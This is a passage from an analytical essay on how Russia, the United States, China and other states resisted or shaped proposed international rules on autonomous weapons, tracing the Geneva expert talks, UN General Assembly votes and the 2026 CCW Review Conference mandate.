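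Mills and Bloomfield (2017), in *African Resistance to the International Criminal Court*, had found that the antipreneur concept had "some, but limited, utility". The new norm in their case was that nobody, including sitting heads of state, should escape prosecution for mass atrocities. Several African governments defended the older norm of immunity. But supporters of the new norm had already written it into the Court's statute, so the procedures protected it. Amending the statute required a majority of about 88 per cent, and France and Britain could veto any attempt to have the Security Council suspend a case.

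Most of the resisters' tactics failed. Only non-cooperation clearly hurt the International Criminal Court, as when governments hosted Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, and did not arrest him. States also changed position. Gambia announced in October 2016 that it would leave the Court, but a new president cancelled the decision the following February.

The autonomous weapons talks differ because the challengers have no treaty yet, so the procedures in Geneva help the defenders. Mills and Bloomfield also kept the original theory's general claim that a stalemate is a win for antipreneurs, though not a resounding one, because only their opponents need something to change.

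### Obstruction in Geneva

*Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) reports that Russian delegations held up substantive talks at the GGE's March and July 2022 sessions with procedural manoeuvres, which it partly blames for the lack of progress that year. It doesn't describe the manoeuvres, and the March session came just after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so Russia may have been obstructing a treaty, fighting a wider diplomatic battle, or both. Some campaigners concluded that they needed another forum. In October, 70 states delivered a joint statement to the General Assembly supporting a ban on some autonomous weapons and regulation of the rest, an approach now usually called two-tier.

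The war also damaged Russia's argument that advanced weapons spare civilians. On 14 July 2022 Russia fired what it called high-precision missiles at Vinnytsia, claiming to have hit a meeting of Ukrainian officers. The missiles struck a residential area and killed more than 20 civilians. Bode and colleagues say that such attacks discredited the Russian case. The attacks are better evidence about Russia's respect for the law than about autonomy, since a precise weapon can still be aimed at an unlawful target. But they are still relevant to Russia's case against new rules, which relied on states applying the existing ones in good faith.

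In 2023 the CCW parties gave the GGE until the Seventh Review Conference in 2026 to develop "a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in Human Rights Watch, *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). This mandate was stronger than the previous one, which had mentioned only "possible measures", but it still required consensus, and an "instrument" could be a treaty or a political declaration. In 2024 and 2025, under a Dutch chair, the experts worked on a "rolling text" with draft definitions, prohibitions and requirements for human oversight (Creutz, *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, 2026). In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that text.

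Russia could have blocked the mandate but did not, which was a small move away from the antipreneurial end of Bloomfield's spectrum. A plausible reason is that a working GGE gave Russia an argument against taking the subject to New York, where the General Assembly was about to vote on it.

### The votes in New York

The General Assembly was a threat to opponents of a treaty because it can start negotiations by a vote. Bode and colleagues point out that the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 and the nuclear ban treaty of 2017 came about this way. Austria led the effort on autonomous weapons. Each resolution went first to the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and then to the full Assembly. The counts show states in favour, against and abstaining, and the last two columns refer to the full Assembly.

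| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | No | Yes |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | No | Yes |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | No | No |

The 2023 figures come from Computer Weekly and Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Action Treaty* (2024). The 2024 figures come from Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and a report by the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. The 2025 figures come from Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

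None of these resolutions opened treaty negotiations. The first asked the Secretary-General for a report. The second set up informal consultations in New York, which 96 states attended in May 2025. The third asked the CCW parties to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations" and encouraged states to hold further exchanges.

The vote totals are a poor measure of support for a treaty. The United States voted yes twice while opposing a treaty, and the yes votes in the First Committee fell slightly each year. A better sign of growing support is that 42 states were prepared by 2025 to say they would negotiate on a particular text.

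According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024), the 2024 resolution had no negotiating mandate because a few states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed it. But these states had no veto in the General Assembly, so the sponsors could have put a stronger text to the vote and chose not to. They may have feared losing votes, or thought a treaty without the main producers was not worth the break with them. Finnemore and Sikkink's idea of critical states explains this choice better than the consensus rule does. Bode and colleagues think a treaty would be worth having even if China, Russia and the United States stayed out at first, because it could still stigmatise the weapons.

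Russia's objections to the resolutions were largely about the forum. In 2023 it voted against the text as a whole and four of its paragraphs, according to the United Nations record of the committee meeting. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) accuses the sponsors of trying to launch a parallel track. It calls the CCW the "only optimal" platform, because the states that develop these weapons take part in it, and rejects "artificial deadlines". States outside the CCW may attend the GGE, as the statement points out, but the main difference between Geneva and New York is how states make decisions there.

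Russia later dismissed the New York consultations as a repetition of well-known positions by a limited number of states, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). Perhaps few of the 96 states said anything new, because the consultations could not decide anything and so gave them little reason to.

### Why the American vote changed

The 2025 resolution was less demanding than the one the United States had supported in 2024. It dropped the New York consultations and backed the work of the GGE, which the United States (2025) had called "the best forum" two weeks before the committee vote. The United States may have objected to the reference to future negotiations, but a change of government seems the more likely explanation for its change of position.

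In autumn 2025, the second Trump administration, which had taken office that January, also opposed a separate resolution on military AI in general. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024. In its *Explanation of vote* on the 2025 resolution, the United States promised to reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". This is indirect evidence because it concerns a different text, but the principle would apply to both. It also matches the pattern in space, where American votes on voluntary measures changed with the president but opposition to a treaty did not.

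India abstained in 2024 but voted for the milder text in 2025, while the United States withdrew its support. India thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns, though it still wanted the matter to stay in the CCW (India 2025).

### Defensive concessions or sincere proposals?

While Russia opposed new rules of any kind, the United States proposed some of its own. In 2023 it launched the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which Creutz takes as a sign that Washington would not accept a treaty. The United States and several allies also tabled draft articles on autonomous weapons in the GGE, presenting their prohibitions as consequences of existing IHL. By October 2025 eleven states had endorsed the articles, most recently Czechia.

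These measures look like defensive concessions, but a state that sincerely preferred voluntary rules might do the same. Bower and Lantis face the same problem in their work on space. They say their account would be in doubt if the United States proposed norms of its own that explicitly sought to change the status quo. In April 2022 the United States announced a moratorium on destructive missile tests against satellites and promoted it as a norm. Bower and Lantis call this a modest step, because the country had done no such test since 2008, and think it was meant to steer diplomacy away from a treaty. That may well be right, but if every American offer counts as defensive, no offer could count against their theory.

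A concession that obliges a state to give up something it does or plans to do is harder to dismiss as a tactic. The American measures seem to require little such sacrifice. Since 2012 a Pentagon directive had required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the United States described that phrase as flexible, with no fixed level for every situation. Bode and colleagues regard it as a way to shape the international debate without constraining the United States. The date suggests some sincerity, however, because the directive came two years before the CCW talks began and so cannot have been a reply to them.

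Another test is whether the United States would let a voluntary text become a step towards a binding one. On space, it refused to link the two, and in 2024 it opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. A further test is whether it would keep promoting its own rules if demand for a treaty faded. Demand has not faded yet, but in October 2025 the administration was still asking other states to endorse the draft articles, despite its hostility to UN control of AI. Internal documents would be the best evidence, but historians may have to wait decades for them.

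On the public record, the United States up to 2025 fits the description of a creative resister better than that of a competitor entrepreneur. Its proposals may still have been sincere, since a government can believe that voluntary standards are the better policy and also want them adopted instead of a treaty.

Open non-conformance is harder to find. Armies were building more autonomous weapons in this period, but governments seldom presented this as defiance of a coming norm, so most of it does not count under Bower and Lantis's rule. The rule therefore leaves out the quiet practice through which armies create their own norms, as Bode and Huelss argued in 2018. Bode and colleagues add the example of air defence systems, whose operators often have little time to veto an attack and may not understand how the system chose the target. They argue that this weak form of control is already becoming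 normal. If they are right, the public acts that Bower and Lantis study are only part of what hinders a ban.

### China

Bode and colleagues compare China, Russia and the United States and find all three sceptical of regulation. Unlike the other two, China says that existing law and weapons reviews are not enough. It supports a legal ban, but only on a very small class of weapons.

China's 2018 definition covers only weapons that are lethal, work without any human control during the whole task, cannot be stopped once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn on their own in ways that exceed human expectations. It excludes any weapon with an off switch, and probably any weapon a competent commander would want to use. IHL already forbids indiscriminate attacks. A ban on this class would barely constrain China, whose armed forces could keep their loitering munitions, which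 circle over an area before striking and can reportedly find and identify targets by themselves.

There is some evidence that China is a competitor entrepreneur. It has asked for a treaty since 2016, and Creutz reports that it accepts the two-tier approach in principle. But it wants a treaty only when "conditions are mature", and it abstained on the Assembly's resolutions in 2024 and 2025. Bode and colleagues, who observed the GGE, saw no urgency in its delegation. Mills and Bloomfield use the term "Trojan Horse" for a state that praises a new norm while mainly protecting the old one.

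Bode and colleagues think that China worries less about machines killing people than about a technologically superior United States using such machines. That fear would give China good reason to want a treaty that binds its rival, and equally good reason to keep building weapons until there is one. The space treaty that China sponsored with Russia was also aimed mostly at American missile defence.

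A clearer test would be whether China accepts a definition that covers weapons it makes. Through 2025, China did not have to decide, because Russia and the United States were already preventing negotiations.

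## The 2026 Review Conference

The experts on autonomous weapons began 2026 with a draft text and a mandate that ran out at the Review Conference in November. When they met on 2 March, over 40 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. By the end of that week the number had passed 70, after a group of African states and others joined, according to WILPF, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among these states, a narrow majority of the 128. The consensus rule still allowed opponents to block negotiations, but they would now be doing so against the wishes of more than half the parties.

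### The last expert session

The GGE's final session was scheduled for 31 August to 4 September, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. On the last day, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, stopped the clock, a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting continue past its deadline. The experts finished in the early hours of 5 September, as Human Rights Watch reported, though officially they adopted their report on the 4th.

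A week later, in den Bosch summarised the result for the committee preparing the Review Conference, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic and unofficial transcript. The agreed text, which is not binding, describes the weapons, affirms that IHL applies to them, and requires control and human judgement so that their use complies with the law. It also includes measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life and to keep people accountable.

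The description matters because Russia had complained since 2018 that nobody could define the weapons. The experts based it on what a weapon can do and did not adopt proposals based on the purpose it was designed for. In den Bosch also explained on the last day, according to a United Nations transcript, how the text treats human choice of targets. A weapon can fall outside the description if the people planning an attack have themselves chosen a specific group, such as one enemy formation, but it is still covered if they give it only a category of targets and it selects which objects to attack.

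The United States praised this as something that had "long eluded us". Russia also welcomed the report, but said that its position on regulation was unchanged. It argued that IHL already applied in full and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, but it did not repeat the complaint about definitions. Russia could still revive that complaint, because the agreed description is only a working one. Still, meeting the objection did not win Russia over, just as the sponsors of the space treaty had failed to win over the United States by accepting many of its criticisms.

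China also joined the consensus. The agreed description appears much broader than the one China proposed in 2018, which left out any weapon that a person could switch off. Because the text is not binding, China's agreement is only weak evidence that it would accept rules covering weapons it makes.

Human Rights Watch called the report "significantly watered down". Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, had reported for Reuters on the Friday that the US and Russia were proposing late changes and deletions to a text that most other countries supported. In a statement a week later, France listed what was missing, including legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters, technical standards for testing, and the practical side of accountability. Panama regretted the lack of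 guidance on how to apply human judgement and control in practice, and the absence of ethics. Neither France nor Panama said which government had objected to which passage.

Austria blamed a few delegations for bringing fundamental changes "at last minute". The United States also named reviews of modified weapons as an unresolved issue, but said the group had run out of time. Both explanations may be right, since late changes take time to discuss.

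A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States wanted something closer to guidelines than a treaty, and it had formally asked at least six governments for their support on the draft. One diplomat thought this showed that the United States was trying to get an agreement, which is possible, because a weak text adopted by consensus suited it better than a breakdown that moved the issue to the UN General Assembly in New York.

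Turkey went further than either in guarding against new legal obligations. Before the text was adopted, it stated for the record that the word "must" referred only to duties each state already had, that accepting the word did not make the rules customary law, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. This was the tactic of preventing precedents that Bloomfield describes, and Turkey used it while the norm was still a draft.

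### Observers and the agenda

A dispute over how observer organisations could speak, rather than over autonomous weapons, disrupted the start of the Review Conference. On 12 and 13 November two annual CCW meetings, one on explosive remnants of war and the other on mines and booby traps, ended without adopting an agenda. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) explains that Russia would accept the agendas only if observer organisations spoke in a single slot at the end of the day, and in a "non-politicised manner". If any state complained of a breach, the whole slot would have to stop.

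Russia was targeting the European Union, which had been an observer since 1995 and regularly used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Ireland said the conditions would give Russia "a prospective veto" over what observers said. The United Kingdom and the United States also objected, which put Russia and the United States, the two main opponents of a treaty, on opposite sides.

When the Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November, Russia blocked its agenda as well, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Politico's account that Russia kept the observers out and that the delegations kept talking informally to get around its veto.

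Bower and Lantis would call Russia's blocking of the agenda procedural resistance. But it is poor evidence that Russia was defending a norm about autonomous weapons, because Russia had just blocked the agenda of a meeting on mines as well. Blocking the agenda did make such a norm easier to defend, since it took time from a five-day conference and put much of the bargaining behind closed doors.

### From a protocol to an instrument

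Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), a clear majority at first backed a plan to negotiate a protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had also asked for binding rules within a year.

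Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published its own tally, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news service, describes the 98 more loosely, as states "supporting or open to" negotiating one. By either description, they make up just over half of the UN's members, well past Finnemore and Sikkink's usual tipping point, but the critical states, here the main producers, had not joined them.

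By Thursday evening, delegations had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. According to Løvold, the text then changed as follows.

| Time | Task proposed for the experts | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | "Negotiate" a legally binding protocol by 2028 | |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" and "instrument or instruments" as alternatives | Verb and outcome both in dispute |
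| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing law | New rules only "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A "protocol" | "Framework" dropped |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol" | Some provisions need not bind |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | Presumption of a protocol dropped |
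| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | No mention of binding force |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" dropped |

The move from a "framework protocol" to a "protocol" does not seem like a concession by the majority, though Løvold counts it as one. Nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was, and a plain protocol is the CCW's usual form for binding rules. The substantive concessions came later, when the delegates gave up first the certainty and then the presumption that the result would be binding.

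Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and is the only source here for the wording of the intermediate drafts. Other reports support the outline of Løvold's account. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, gives the same final verb and calls the agreement "softened". A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that countries wanting rules had given way in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30 a.m., according to the NPR report that Stanciuc cites.

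### The mandate for 2027 and 2028

The experts now have two years to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons. Jurist reports that they will then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, likewise says that whether the instrument is binding depends on the experts' recommendation. The mandate also leaves open what the instrument will prohibit, because the reference to prohibitions was removed in the last hours.

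The wording of the 2026 mandate is still a little stronger than that of earlier mandates. The parties asked for "possible measures" in 2021 and for elements of an instrument in 2023. UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office, reproduces the 2023 mandate. The 2026 mandate uses the 2021 verb "elaborate" again, but applies it to the instrument itself. None of the three mandates requires a treaty.

Russia and the United States already had a veto over any later move to binding rules, although Løvold complains that the new process gives them one. If the experts cannot agree on a recommendation in 2028, or a later meeting of the parties cannot agree to act on one, the CCW will again fail to produce a treaty, however good the draft is.

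### Who blocked what

Russia's part is better documented. According to Løvold, on the last night Russia reportedly refused both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates also told each other that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. That may have been true, but it is also a convenient claim for a negotiator, because nobody in the room can check or dispute it. Politico and the Associated Press also put Russia at the centre of the obstruction.

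The accounts are less clear about the United States. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States in the headline, and Jurist says that opposition from major powers, including these two, prevented a mandate to negotiate. A Reuters story published in The Straits Times on the opening day, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), predicted that both would resist. Yet Løvold describes no draft that Russia would have accepted and the United States refused. The Americans probably would have refused a draft even if Russia had accepted it, given what they had asked for, but as in 2018, Russia's objection made an American one unnecessary.

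Russia repeated its 2021 arguments that existing law was enough and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. In September it wanted the GGE to "remain a forum for discussions". The United States also relied on existing law but argued that the experts needed to work out how that law applies. It suggested a multi-year mandate with more sessions, specialist subgroups, and voluntary exchanges on what states already do. At the conference it proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR.

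Some of the American suggestions are sensible. In 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group could not settle how to review modified weapons, so it may well need subgroups. But five years is a long time when the technology is changing this fast, and the proposal ruled out binding rules before the work had begun.

EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France wanted a "hybrid document", partly binding and partly not, while Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. Løvold's account leaves out this German support for the word "instrument", which appears in the final text and is usually blamed on other governments.

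### Antipreneurs or creative resisters?

None of the reports on the conference uses Bloomfield's terms, so the labels that follow are drawn here from the record.

Russia and the United States both made concessions, which a pure antipreneur would not do, so Løvold overstates their success in writing that they got what they had sought. Russia wanted a forum for discussion but accepted a group instructed to draft an instrument. The United States wanted five years of work on guidelines but accepted two years of work on a text whose status is undecided.

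Russia, though, conceded only on process. It accepted no change in the norm itself, and the mandate does not require it to change its views or conduct. It had good reason to let the talks continue, since it had told the preparatory committee that discussing the subject in any other forum would be "counterproductive", and a collapse in Geneva would have made another forum more likely. "Pure antipreneur" remains the best label for Russia, as long as "pure" allows for some bargaining over meetings and mandates.

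Russia had affirmed the need for human control for years while insisting that states choose its form. This weakens the argument that Russia is a creative resister because it joined the consensus on the September text, which requires control and human judgement.

The United States was a creative resister before the conference and remained one after accepting the mandate. It offered its own voluntary standards, helped to write the description of the weapons, and treated the GGE's paragraphs on human judgement as an advance. But if the diplomat who spoke of a hardened position was right, it moved towards the antipreneurial end of the spectrum in 2026. In October, a month before the conference, the Pentagon also set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Bower and Lantis would not count that as resistance unless the United States had linked it to the talks, but a government that has just created a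 command for these weapons has more to lose from a treaty on them.

France seems closest to a competitor entrepreneur. It told the preparatory committee that the new mandate could be a mandate to negotiate, so its dispute with the seven states was about how much of the result should be binding and how far to go to reach consensus.

In Bloomfield's account, creative resisters make concessions to norm entrepreneurs, but on the last night in Geneva the majority made most of the concessions, to Russia and the United States. The seven states and their allies outnumbered their opponents but gave up wording they wanted because they needed an agreement that night more than Russia did.

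### A step forward?

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks, and noted that the consensus rule had prevented an immediate treaty mandate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it might also be seen as falling short. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to start by the end of 2026.

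The ICRC said it "regrets" the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, said the states were putting off the problem for two more years. In *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, Ziegler (2026), who teaches international law in Lausanne, is less positive about the outcome than the Swiss government.

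The Swiss are right that the new mandate went further than the previous one, but the critics were comparing it with what a clear majority had supported on Tuesday, and it fell far short of that. The September session gives a reason to side with the critics about what comes next. The experts had a detailed text and a firm deadline then, but still lost important parts of the text to a few delegations in the final week. The new mandate gives those delegations the same opportunity in 2028.

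The Swiss would probably answer that a treaty would protect few people if the main military powers refused to join it. The strength of that argument depends on whether those powers will ever agree to binding rules in the CCW, and in 2026 neither Russia nor the United States gave any sign that it would.

### Leaving the CCW

Løvold concluded that states serious about legal rules would now have to pursue them elsewhere. On the Saturday before the conference, Grete Herlofson, the secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, had already urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the 1997 landmine treaty and the cluster munitions treaty. She said she would have been "very surprised" if Russia and the United States had accepted legal limits in the CCW.

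Such a process needs governments to run it, but several supporters of a treaty did not want to leave the convention. In a September statement, South Africa asked for a clear negotiating mandate and warned against moving the talks elsewhere, saying that splitting them across several forums would deepen divisions. South Korea and India, which were less keen on a treaty, also warned against fragmentation. Panama was more impatient. It doubted that another round of the same discussions was worth the cost, and proposed limiting the group's meetings to five days if the parties merely renewed the old mandate.

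Panama also suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention, which governs amendments and new protocols. That would keep the subject within the CCW, where states could probably raise the same objections. Leaving the CCW would remove the Russian veto, but the campaign could not count on all of its 98 states to follow. Some were merely open to a treaty, and even a government that wants one may want it negotiated in Geneva, as South Africa's statement shows.
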